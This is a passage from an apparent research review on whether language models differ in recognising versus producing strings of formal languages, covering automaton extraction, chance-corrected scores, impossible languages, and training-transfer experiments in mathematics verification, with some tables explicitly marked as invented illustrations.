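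Tokenisation can make recognition and production different tasks even when the symbols look the same. A model may read 0101 as one token but write it as two, and Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade point out that it may treat the two versions differently. They used models that read and write individual bytes. With other models, an experimenter can separate the symbols with spaces in both tasks and check that each symbol is a single token. Repeating the test with another alphabet also helps, because Ghosh and colleagues found that the choice of symbols affects how well models learn from examples in a prompt.

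Written reasoning can favour whichever task allows more of it. A model that can work through the automaton's states before giving a verdict has an advantage over one that must write a string immediately. In production, reasoning also lets the model check a draft and replace it, so the score combines both skills. Each task should therefore be tested both without reasoning and with it, using the same limit on reasoning length for both tasks. Gupta and colleagues tried prompts with and without reasoning and reported the better result for each model. Experimenters who do this should try the same number of prompts for each task and choose between them on a separate set of strings, because picking the best of several scores inflates the result by chance.

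Finally, asking a model to judge its own strings is a different test from asking it to judge sampled ones. Its own strings may be mostly valid and very similar to each other, and may contain the same mistakes it makes when judging. Suppose a model treats c as worth 1 instead of 2 in the divisible-by-3 pattern. It may write bbc and then accept it, because it counts the sum as 3 both times. The true sum is 4, so it is wrong both to write the string and to accept it.

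A model might also favour text it recognises as its own. Pasternak cites evidence that some models can identify their own outputs. To measure this effect, an experimenter can give the model its own strings and another model's, with the same lengths and the same share of members in each set. Song and colleagues used a stricter comparison to test whether a model has special access to itself. They checked whether a model's answers predicted its own string probabilities better than they predicted a nearly identical model's, and found no evidence that they did. The main recognition score should come only from strings the experimenter sampled.

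### Extracting an automaton from a model

A sample mostly shows the strings a model generates often, whereas automaton extraction is meant to describe every string it can generate. Before extracting an automaton, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade fix a sampling rule such as top-p, which determines which strings the model can generate.

Their method extends L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. It asks whether particular strings belong to the set and treats two beginnings as the same state until it finds an ending that separates them. If the model can write exactly the divisible-by-3 language, the extraction may go like this:

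1. The model can write the empty string but not b, so these need separate states.
2. It cannot write c or bb either, so the first draft of the automaton puts them in the same state as b.
3. The draft therefore rejects bbb, but the model can write it. Adding b to bb gives a string in the set, while adding b to b does not, so bb needs a third state.
4. The string c moves to that state too, because the model can write cb. Every other beginning now fits one of the three states.

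The extended method also compares which symbols the draft and the model allow next. If the draft allows no way to complete the beginning of a string but the model does, the method has the model complete it, producing a string that the draft gets wrong.

An experimenter can then compare the extracted automaton with the correct one and list the strings on which they disagree. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade did this with a small transformer trained on strings with an odd number of ones. All 1,000 strings they sampled from it were valid, but the extracted automaton had 26 states instead of 2. It took 16 seconds to list 1,000 strings on which the two automata disagreed, and 987 were real errors. For example, the transformer could not write 0010000000000, which has one 1, but could write 00100000000010, which has two.

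The experimenter can find the set of strings that a model accepts by applying L* to its accept-or-reject outputs. Comparing the two extracted automata then gives strings that the model can write but rejects, and strings that it accepts but cannot write. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade compared two language models in the same way and found that the smaller one generally allowed too many strings and the larger one too few.

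The result depends on the sampling rule. For the smaller model and the pattern that repeats 10, raising the top-p value from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of wrong strings in the extracted automaton from 2 to over 500. Extraction can also be slow. The automaton for a poorly trained model may need thousands of states, and some runs did not finish within a day. The listed errors need checking against the model, because in tests of the two language models on nested brackets, only 83% to 85% were errors the model actually made.

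### Reporting the four outcomes

Each corrected score needs an uncertainty interval, and the correction widens that interval. With 500 members and 500 non-members, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of about 0.025, while the corrected score of 0.60 has a margin of about 0.05. Repeated answers to the same request are not independent, so they narrow the interval less than answers to new requests do.

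For networks trained from scratch, differences between training runs may affect measured accuracy more than the choice of test strings does. Butoi and colleagues trained ten LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, to recognise strings with an odd number of ones. The networks' mean accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols was 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A confidence interval calculated from one network's results on the test strings would leave out most of that variation.

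To sort patterns into the four outcomes, an experimenter needs a pass mark chosen before the test. The table below shows invented results for one model, with a pass mark of 0.8 on the corrected scale. For each pattern, the recognition test uses 500 members and 500 non-members, and the production test uses 500 different ten-symbol beginnings that the model must extend to 20 symbols. The margins give 95% intervals, and a skill is undecided if its interval includes 0.8.

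| Pattern | Balanced accuracy | Corrected recognition | Valid rate | Corrected production | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last bits are equal | 97% | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 96% | 0.92 ± 0.03 | Judges and writes well |
| Odd number of ones | 80% | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 95% | 0.90 ± 0.04 | Writes well only |
| Divisible by 3 | 95% | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 60% | 0.40 ± 0.06 | Judges well only |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 55% | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 38% | 0.07 ± 0.06 | Does neither well |
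| Even number of b's among a, b and c | 91% | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 96% | 0.92 ± 0.03 | Writes well, judging undecided |

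## What models do when tested both ways

Gupta and colleagues tested the same models on both skills, using their random three-state automata. The completion task tests production: a model gets example members and must extend a new beginning into another member. The labelling task tests recognition: the model gets a string with a label after each symbol, 1 if the string so far is a member and 0 if not, and must supply the missing last label. The 25 models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Falcon 7B to GPT-5 (released in August 2025).

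### Models against short rules

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram rules, which use only the last few symbols. In labelling, the 3-gram rule finds earlier occurrences of the last symbol and the verdict before it, and copies the verdict that usually followed. In completion, it finds where the last two symbols of the beginning occur near the end of the example strings, and copies the most common ending.

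When the prompt did not describe the automaton, the best n-gram rule beat every model on both tasks. In completion, even the 2-gram rule, which uses a single symbol, was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A program that ignored the beginning and added an ending common among the examples reached 84.7%. In labelling, the 4-gram rule reached 91.1%, compared with 88.7% for the best model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though most models beat the 2-gram rule's 74.5%.

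One model, a chat version of GPT-3.5, gave almost no usable completions. Of the other 24 models, 23 scored higher in labelling than in completion. Guessing also scores higher in labelling, so this difference alone doesn't show that the models are better at recognition. A random ending produces a string the automaton accepts 53.3% of the time, while always giving the verdict that is more often right for that automaton succeeds 68.9% of the time. The best attainable score, however, is lower in labelling. A program that tries every three-state automaton gets 96.4% in labelling and 100% in completion.

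Gupta and colleagues report only raw percentages. The chance-correction formula turns them into a scale on which 0 is guessing and 100 is the best attainable result:

| | Completion, raw | Labelling, raw | Completion, corrected | Labelling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.8% | 87.5% | 44 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% | 53 | 53 |
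| o3-mini | 81.1% | 74.7% | 60 | 21 |
| 2-gram rule | 83.3% | 74.5% | 64 | 20 |
| 6-gram rule | 91.7% | 93.5% | 82 | 89 |

All 18 open models still do better at labelling after the correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 no longer do better at labelling, and o3-mini is far better at completion. But Gupta and colleagues tested these three models on only 30 automata because of the cost. The 95% interval for each of GPT-5's corrected scores runs from about 40 to 66, so the true gap could be sizeable in either direction. For o3-mini, the intervals are 49 to 70 for completion and 7 to 36 for labelling, so its gap is probably real. But the 2-gram rule has almost the same pair of scores as o3-mini, which suggests that crude methods earn more credit on completion than on labelling.

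The corrected scores also depend on what counts as guessing. The constant verdict is the better of two guesses for each automaton, chosen with hindsight. If the chance level for labelling is instead a coin toss, which is right half the time, the labelling scores rise to 81 for Llama 3 8B, 80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72 for GPT-5 and 53 for o3-mini, and only o3-mini is still better at completion. If the chance level for completion were the score of the program that ignores the beginning, every model's corrected completion score would be negative.

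### What each prompt gives away

Gupta and colleagues used the divisible-by-3 pattern to examine how much the verdicts in the labelling prompt help a model. If the new symbol is a, the verdict stays the same. If the last verdict was 1 and the new symbol is b or c, the new verdict is 0. With these two rules, a model can settle five of the nine combinations of remainder and new symbol without knowing the remainder. In the other four, the last verdict was 0 and the new symbol is b or c, so the answer depends on whether the remainder was 1 or 2.

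Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 93.5% of the time on the easy cases but only 43.8% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of its explanations and found that it generally relied on such short rules. None of its 1,000 explanations contained the word "sum". A model can therefore label most strings correctly without tracking the remainder, but it needs the remainder to reliably complete a string from a given beginning.

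The completion prompt told the model that the strings follow a simple grammar and asked it to infer that grammar, while the labelling prompt only asked for the next element of a sequence. This advantage seems to have mattered little. When Gupta and colleagues added to the labelling prompt that a consistent grammar generates the sequence, GPT-5's score rose from 83.6% to 85.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at about 87%, and GPT-4o's fell by a point.

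Punctuation mattered more. The labelling prompt put commas between the symbols, while the completion prompt ran them together. Gupta and colleagues repeated the completion task with commas, and all 21 models for which they report results did worse. Llama 3 8B dropped from 73.8% to 61.5%, which lowers its corrected completion score from 44 to 18. With the same punctuation in both tasks, its corrected labelling score is 50 points higher than its completion score, up from 24.

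Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 30 to 600 for one open model, Mistral Nemo Minitron 8B. With more examples, the model overtook the 4-gram and 5-gram rules in labelling and roughly matched the 6-gram rule. It improved in completion too, but always did worse than the 4-gram rule.

### How describing the automaton changed the results

Gupta and colleagues tried several prompts on the proprietary models. Some gave no description of the automaton and asked either for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning. Another explained that an automaton with three states had produced the verdicts. Yet another described the automaton as a house with three rooms, where each portal in a room always leads to the same place and the walls are red or green. In the table, each pair gives the corrected completion score and then the corrected labelling score, and a dash means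 that the model rarely gave a usable answer:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description, immediate answer | 40 / 54 | – / 65 | – / 14 | 53 / 53 |
| No description, with reasoning | 46 / −4 | 63 / 19 | 60 / 21 | 47 / 53 |
| Automaton described, with reasoning | 30 / −4 | 66 / 27 | 10 / 63 | 27 / 101 |
| House story, with reasoning | 45 / 50 | 57 / 51 | 35 / 85 | 73 / 101 |

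Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near tie in the first set of results compares completions written after reasoning with labels given immediately. When it reasoned in both tasks, it scored 63 in completion and 19 in labelling. GPT-4o was better at labelling when it answered immediately and better at completion when it reasoned. With the house story, the order reversed for o3-mini, from 60 and 21 to 35 and 85.

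GPT-5 gained the most from a description. The house story raised its completion score from 77.9% to 87.5% and its labelling score from 83.6% to 96.6%. It then labelled as well as the program that tries every automaton, and its corrected labelling score passed 100 only because of sampling error. Its completion score was still below the 4-gram rule's 89.6%. With the plainer description of the automaton, GPT-5 labelled equally well, but its completion score fell to 66.0%.

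One likely reason the description helped labelling more is that the two tasks provide different evidence. In labelling, a model that knows there are three states can test a guess about the automaton against 29 verdicts in a row and drop it at the first mismatch. In completion, each example shows only that the automaton accepts after ten symbols. The completion examples nearly always contain enough information, since the exhaustive program succeeds, but a model has to search much longer to use it.

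In a smaller test, Gupta and colleagues gave each model the pattern, so that it had nothing to infer, and asked whether a string matched it. The pattern was the regular expression `ab(abc)+`, in which the plus sign means "one or more times". Every string either matched or was one substitution away from one that did. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 were right every time. These models can evidently read such strings, so their weak completions must have another cause. Two versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B both scored 79.5% in completion, but one scored 100% on the regular expression test and the other only 56%. The models were not asked to write strings that matched the expression, so the test cannot show whether they are better at recognising or producing strings when they know the pattern.

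### English turned into an "impossible" language

Linguists call a language impossible if they believe people could not acquire it. *Mission* (2024) includes 15 such languages, all made from English. Some shuffle the words of a sentence, some reverse all or part of it, and others mark verbs according to a counting rule. Researchers have used languages like these to test whether language models favour human languages, mostly by measuring how quickly the models learn or how well they predict new text.

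Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, tested both recognition and production in models similar to GPT-2 that they had trained on altered versions of English. They tested recognition with BLiMP. This benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one (*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, 2026). To test production, they assessed the quality of the sentences the models wrote at different lengths.

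The models' performance on the pairs declined only gradually. The decline depended on information locality, which is how close together a language puts the words that help predict one another. When writing sentences, the models failed much more clearly, producing substantially fewer high-quality ones at longer lengths. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that such languages may not exist because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on, even if they could tell good sentences from bad ones.

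Generating a sentence is a harder test than judging a minimal pair, though. Random guessing gets half the pairs right, and the model has to detect only one difference. To generate a correct sentence, it has to get every part right. A minimal pair also tests only which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, and a model that samples its words will sometimes produce the less probable one.

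Suppose a sentence has several points where a model must choose between a right and a wrong form, such as "barks" and "bark". Each minimal pair differs at one such point. The table shows how a model would do if it gave the right form the same probability at every point:

| Probability of the right form | Pairs passed | Written sentences correct, 5 points | Written sentences correct, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
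| 90% | 100% | 59% | 35% |
| 75% | 100% | 24% | 6% |
| 60% | 100% | 8% | 0.6% |

The recognition score stays perfect while accuracy in writing falls sharply, especially in longer sentences, although both come from the same probabilities. A real model's probabilities vary from point to point, so the ranking within some pairs would reverse and its recognition score would decline gradually. The results of Janarthan and colleagues therefore fit both the view that checking is easier and the view that recognition and production are one ability. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking the models to judge whole sentences with many kinds of errors, or by letting them choose between only two continuations when they write.

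Passing a minimal-pair test may also require little more than remembering short phrases. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs with polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or a question around them. Of the factors it examined, the best predictor of a model's success was whether n-gram counts (counts of short word sequences) could solve the pair. This held for every language, model size and training method tested. A model could pass many such pairs and still fail to keep distant parts of a long sentence consistent.

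Length can also help. *Language Re-generation* (2026) tested how well models reconstruct sentences from altered versions. Longer sentences were easier to recover when the alteration preserved local structure, but models failed completely when the whole sentence was shuffled. Alterations that made sentences harder to recover also made the language harder to learn.

Larger models may give different results from models similar to GPT-2. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on impossible languages and found that it could learn them if the alteration preserved the meaning. A shuffle that turns "The earth revolves around the sun" into "The sun revolves around the earth" loses the meaning, because the reader can't recover the original. The study also found that larger models can learn impossible languages that smaller ones cannot. It doesn't compare writing with judging, so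 it is unknown whether the gap that Janarthan and colleagues found would shrink in larger models.

### Concepts that models can define

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

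Mancoridis and colleagues treat understanding as recognition. They describe a person's understanding of a concept as a function that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can show that someone has the right function. A model has "potemkin" understanding, named after sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but is wrong about other strings.

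The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. It tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then judged whether given examples fitted a concept, wrote new examples under set conditions (such as a fixed number of players in game theory), and edited examples so that they would fit or stop fitting.

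Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The models judged about 28% of the examples wrongly, while 40% of the examples they wrote were wrong. The failure rate for editing was also 0.40. The reported failure rate for judging is 0.55 because it is double the error rate, so that guessing gives a failure rate of 1. Six of the seven models made fewer errors in judging than in writing. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was wrong about 25% of the time in judging and 23% in writing.

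Doubling the error rate, which is equivalent to correcting for chance, gives a score of 45 for judging. The score for writing is 60, assuming a model has almost no chance of writing a valid example by luck. The correction puts writing ahead for all seven models, in line with the paradox West and colleagues proposed. Each model wrote only about one example per concept, so most of the individual gaps are small compared with their uncertainty, but the overall gap of 15 points is about four times its standard error.

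Even the overall gap is hard to interpret because the two tasks used different material. For psychology, the models judged Reddit forum comments that behavioural scientists had labelled. A real comment may be a borderline case of a bias, while a model writing its own example can invent an obvious one. Grading also differed. For game theory, economics students wrote the examples that the models judged, while a program graded the examples that the models wrote. The conditions limited how far the models could rely on easy examples, but did not make the examples they wrote as difficult as the ones they judged.

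Most of these concepts are also looser than a formal pattern. A program can check which player has a dominant strategy in a game, but not whether a comment shows the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. A wrong answer about such a comment may reflect disagreement about what counts as the fallacy, rather than a failure to apply a known rule.

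### The same text under writing and judging prompts

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, tested whether a model gives a text the same probabilities when prompted to write as when prompted to judge. They had Llama 3.1 8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. They then fed the same poems back to the model, first after a reworded request for a poem and then after a request to rate one.

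Rewording the request changed a token's probability by 0.010 on average, and asking for a rating changed it by 0.034. With four writing prompts and three judging prompts, switching from writing to judging changed the probability 1.8 times as much as switching between two writing prompts. Four other open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same kind of difference. The difference was largest at the start of a poem and shrank as the model read more, though it remained clear in two of the models.

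This is a problem for the simplest version of the single-ability view, in which a model uses one set of probabilities for both tasks. But a shift in probability may not be an error. Anyone could have written a poem that a model is asked to rate, so even a perfect predictor would give its words different probabilities than if it were writing the poem itself. Marklová and colleagues did not score the models' ratings, and there is no pattern that a poem about a hedgehog must match to be correct.

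*Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares production and interpretation using pronouns. After "John infuriated Bill", people tend to write about John next, and after "John praised Bill" they tend to write about Bill. If the next sentence already begins with "He", readers take it to mean John, the subject, more often than writers choose to continue with him when no pronoun is given.

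Three of the four models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the size of the fourth, GPT-4o, is not public. The models generally showed the effect of the verb less often in production than in interpretation. With some prompts, Llama 3.1 8B showed the effect in interpretation and the opposite effect in production. The results changed with the wording of the prompts, and most of the models came closest to people's responses when asked simple yes-or-no questions. Both continuations are grammatical, so the study measures preferences in meaning, not whether a model can recognise or write members of a language.

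### Tests from 2026

*GlossoGen* (2026) tests language models on languages they develop while communicating with one another, so they cannot have memorised these languages from training text. It separately scores how accurately a model decodes messages and how accurately it produces them, including messages with constructions that had not come up before. But decoding a message means recovering its meaning, which is a different task from deciding whether it follows the language's rules.

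A limited search in December 2026 found no study that tests that year's leading models on both judging and writing strings for the same formal patterns. GPT-5 is the newest model in the comparisons above, and its scores for both tasks come from 30 automata with three states each.

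## Does training on one skill improve the other?

A model that is good at both recognition and production may have learned the two separately, or practice at one may have improved the other. Experimenters cannot tell which happened from a finished model's scores, so they have to control what the model trains on and then test both skills. Researchers have run parts of this experiment on string patterns, mathematics problems and invented facts, and the results vary with the material.

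### A four-way training experiment

A complete experiment starts with four copies of one model. One copy trains only on recognition, one only on production, one on both and one on neither. The experimenter then tests every copy on both skills. Transfer is a gain in one skill that comes from training only on the other. A transfer ratio compares this gain with the gain from training the skill directly:

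transfer ratio = (score after training on the other skill − untrained score) / (score after training on this skill − untrained score)

These are invented results for the divisible-by-3 pattern:

| Training | Balanced accuracy in recognition | Valid rate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 33% |
| Production only | 62% | 93% |
| Recognition only | 90% | 45% |
| Both | 88% | 91% |

Production training raises recognition by 12 points and recognition training raises it by 40, so the transfer ratio is 30%. Recognition training raises the valid rate by 12 points and production training raises it by 60, so the ratio in that direction is 20%. A ratio of 100% means that training on the other skill works as well as direct training, and a negative ratio means that it makes performance worse.

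Correcting scores for chance doesn't change the ratio of gains, because the correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by another fixed number, and both cancel out. The ratio becomes unreliable when direct training achieves little. If direct training gains only 1 point, an error of 1 point in the score after training on the other skill changes the ratio by 100 percentage points.

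It is hard to give both copies equal data, because recognition training needs non-members, while production training normally uses only members. If each copy trains on 10,000 strings and half of the recognition strings are non-members, the production copy trains on twice as many members. Matching the number of members instead gives the recognition copy more strings in total. Equal computation is also hard to define, because the same number of training steps can take much more computation for a copy that writes longer answers.

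A small network trained only on production has no output for verdicts. The experimenter can freeze the network, add a recognition head and train only the head on labelled strings. The experimenter should do the same with an untrained network for comparison, because a head can learn something even from random internal numbers. Scoring recognition by string probability avoids the extra head, but production training changes those probabilities directly. The high scores that Ghosh and colleagues found after fine-tuning are based on string probabilities, so they do not show that the models would give correct verdicts if asked.

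### String patterns

Butoi and colleagues compared four ways of training networks on 18 formal languages. All four included recognition training, so the experiment tests whether production training helps a network that is also learning to recognise. It has no production-only networks and cannot give a transfer ratio. The training minimised a total loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are:

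total loss = recognition loss + w₁ × language-modelling loss + w₂ × next-symbol loss

The recognition loss depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct verdict. The language-modelling loss depends on the probability that it gives to each symbol that actually comes next. The next-symbol loss depends on how well it marks each possible next symbol as valid or invalid. Suppose the pattern is an odd number of ones and the training string is 01. After the 0, the language-modelling loss trains the network to predict 1, because 1 comes next in this string. The next-symbol loss trains the network to mark both 0 and 1 as valid and the end token as invalid, which gives it information about strings that may not be in the training data.

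Setting w₁ or w₂ to zero removes that part of the loss, which gives the four combinations. Butoi and colleagues applied the two extra losses only to members. They trained simple recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters. For each language and architecture, they trained ten networks with each loss and compared the average test accuracies. The table counts how often each loss had the highest average when the strings used to monitor training were as short as the training strings, with at most 40 symbols:

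| Best loss | Transformer | RNN | LSTM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 9 | 6 | 13 | 28 |
| Recognition and next-symbol sets | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Either combination with language modelling | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Two of the four losses include language modelling. If the extra losses had no effect, one of those two would come first in about 27 of the 54 comparisons, but one of them did in only 10. Ordinary production training therefore seems to have hindered recognition more often than it helped.

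The averages conceal large effects in both directions. Two patterns show this well, one in which the first and last bits are equal and one with an odd number of ones:

| Loss | Equal ends, RNN | Equal ends, LSTM | Odd ones, RNN | Odd ones, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 50.4% | 83.1% | 50.7% | 66.4% |
| With language modelling | 50.6% | 55.4% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| With next-symbol sets | 55.6% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 90.2% |
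| With both | 60.1% | 50.4% | 70.6% | 61.3% |

For the equal-ends pattern, the next-symbol loss lowered the LSTMs' average accuracy by 22 points. But the best RNN reached 100% with that loss, and no RNN exceeded 52% without it. The RNNs trained with it averaged 55.6%, which is what one perfect network and nine at chance level would produce. With only ten networks for each loss and such wide differences between them, some of the first places in the count must be due to luck.

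The weak effect of the next-symbol loss is surprising, because Sarrof and colleagues proved that a state space model that predicts these sets perfectly needs only one more layer to become a recogniser. The effect may be weak because the extra losses apply only to strings that match the pattern, where every symbol is valid. They therefore give the network no practice at detecting an invalid symbol and storing that information until the end of the string.

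Training models as recognisers also changed which architectures did best. Delétang and colleagues had found that recurrent networks excel at the equal-ends pattern and that transformers struggle with it. In Butoi and colleagues' experiments, transformers averaged 99% on it, while LSTMs averaged 83% and RNNs 60%. The ranking also differed for tasks such as reversing a string, binary addition and sorting, but not for operations on a stack. In both studies, transformers did badly at deciding whether the number of ones is odd.

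The distinction between producing and recognising cannot explain all of these differences. Delétang and colleagues had already posed the equal-ends pattern as a yes-or-no question, and the order still reversed. Butoi and colleagues suggest that their RNNs may have benefited from several layers, a different activation function, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

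### Learning a grammar from labels

Theory gives a reason to expect some transfer when a pattern has hidden structure. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies random grammars with several layers of placeholders. Each placeholder becomes two or three symbols in the layer below, until only the symbols of the finished sentence remain. The learner sees the sentence and its label, which is the top placeholder, but none of the structure in between.

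Their algorithm looks for neighbouring pairs and triples of symbols that have the same statistical relationship to the label. These probably come from the same placeholder, so the algorithm groups them, replaces them with that placeholder and repeats the process one layer up. It ends with a list of the grammar's rules, which a program can use both to label sentences and to write new ones. This means the algorithm learns both skills from labels alone.

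Neural networks may learn in a similar way. Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on the labels and measured how many sentences they needed. In one series of grammars, that number grew with the square of the number of symbols in each layer, as it does for the algorithm. But the researchers did not have these networks write sentences. Every training sentence came from the grammar, so the networks learned to classify members, not to reject non-members.

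### Training models to solve mathematics problems

In mathematics, production means solving a problem, and recognition means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge answers. They used about 17,000 problems and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

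Both kinds of training used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's outputs. In production training, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, and each earns a reward if its final answer is correct. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight are correct, each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6.

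In verification training, the model is given a problem with one of its own earlier answers and is rewarded for judging that answer correctly. Chen and colleagues removed problems that the model had never answered correctly and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The amount of computing was not exactly equal, because verification training first has to generate the answers to be judged.

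To test verification, they asked the models to judge solutions written by a different model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The last column of the table is the transfer ratio from production to verification:

| Model | Untrained | After production training | After verification training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% (+0.37) | 62.31% (+16.73) | 2% |
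| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% (−4.63) | 65.69% (+5.87) | −79% |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% (+4.38) | 69.50% (+5.04) | 87% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a corresponding improvement in verification. The 1.5B and 3B results support this, but the 7B model gained almost as much from production training as from direct practice at verification. Production training changed verification accuracy by an average of 0.04 points across the three models, but this is poor evidence that no transfer takes place, because the loss at 3B almost exactly cancels the gains at the other two sizes.

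Three models are too few to show that transfer grows with size, especially since the ratio falls between 1.5B and 3B. The scores are plain accuracies, so they don't show whether the 3B model became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones or only changed how often it accepted solutions.

### Training models to check answers

Transfer seems stronger in the other direction. The models that had trained only on verification solved about as many problems as those that had trained on production. Chen and colleagues also trained models on both skills, alternating between periods of production and verification. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

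| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verification only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both, alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

The averages are similar, but the results differ between problem sets. At 7B, verification training led by 3.8 points on MATH500 and trailed by 6.4 on the 2025 AIME, an American competition.

The comparison also lacks the score of an untrained model, and two kinds of training can match because neither achieved much. Chen and colleagues give untrained scores for the 1.5B model in a separate test on four of the sets. The model answered each problem 32 times, and its most common answer counted:

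| Training of the 1.5B model | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 52.2% | 22.4% | 14.3% | 23.1% |
| Production only | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.4% | 15.8% | 23.4% |
| Verification only | 3.3% | 55.2% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 25.1% |

Production training raised the average by only 0.3 points and verification training raised it by about 2.1, so the transfer ratio is nearly 700%. This ratio means little because the gain from production training is so small. The AIME set has 30 problems, so one correct answer changes the score on it by 3.3 points. Without that set, the gains are 1.5 and 2.8 points, and the ratio falls to about 180%. Verification training did help the 1.5B model in this test, but production training helped so little that its gain was easy to match.

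The models trained on verification also wrote much shorter solutions. At 7B, they averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after production training. Chen and colleagues think these models are better at noticing when a solution has gone wrong, and so make fewer pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then gave these solutions to the models. The model trained on verification recovered from the mistakes more often than both the untrained model and the one trained on production.

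### Does checking an answer mean solving the problem?

The main objection is that verification training may also have given the model practice at solving problems. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the model receives the problem and a final answer, but not the reasoning that led to it. Checking an answer of 59, for example, probably requires solving the problem and seeing whether the result is 59.

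A reward for correct verdicts on proposed answers would also favour correct solving, although no part of it is for production. Suppose the model solves the problem in its working, then accepts the proposed answer only if it matches its own. When its solution is correct, its verdict is always correct and earns the reward. When its solution is wrong, it rejects nearly every proposed answer, which earns the reward only about half the time because half of the proposed answers are wrong.

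A model that solves a share s of the problems and judges in this way gives correct verdicts with a frequency of:

s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2

With the average solving rates after verification training, the formula gives 61%, 65% and 69% for the three model sizes, close to the measured verification accuracies of 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%. The match may be a coincidence, since the formula assumes equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and the two tests may contain different mixtures of problems. But it shows that these models could have reached their verification scores with solving as their only method of checking.

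After production training, the same formula gives 60%, 64% and 69%. The 7B model's verification score of 68.8% was close to the formula's 69%, but the smaller models scored only 46% and 55%. The smaller models may have been able to solve some problems whose answers they still judged incorrectly. If so, verification training partly taught them to use an ability they already had.

Results from an earlier method give the objection some indirect support. In *VeriThinker* (2025), Chen and colleagues trained models to imitate verdicts on other models' answers in a fixed format. This shortened the models' solutions but sometimes made them slightly less accurate. A fixed format may leave less room for solving the problem while judging the answer, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

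A better test would use problems that are much quicker to check than to solve, such as factoring large numbers, because practice at checking factors would involve little practice at finding them. An experimenter could also require the model to give its verdict without writing any working first. String patterns would suit such a test too, because a model can check a given string by running an automaton over it, without producing a string of its own. The results in mathematics do not show that learning to recognise a pattern would help a model to produce strings that match it.

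### Facts learned from plain statements

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested both skills on 150 invented facts, which no model could have learned already. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

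This counts as production training because the models learned to predict the words of the sentences, but the training included no questions. Afterwards, the models had to name the cure in the production test and judge whether a proposed cure was correct in the verification test. Both tests therefore required them to use the facts in a new way. No copy was trained directly on verification questions, so the experiment gives no transfer ratio.

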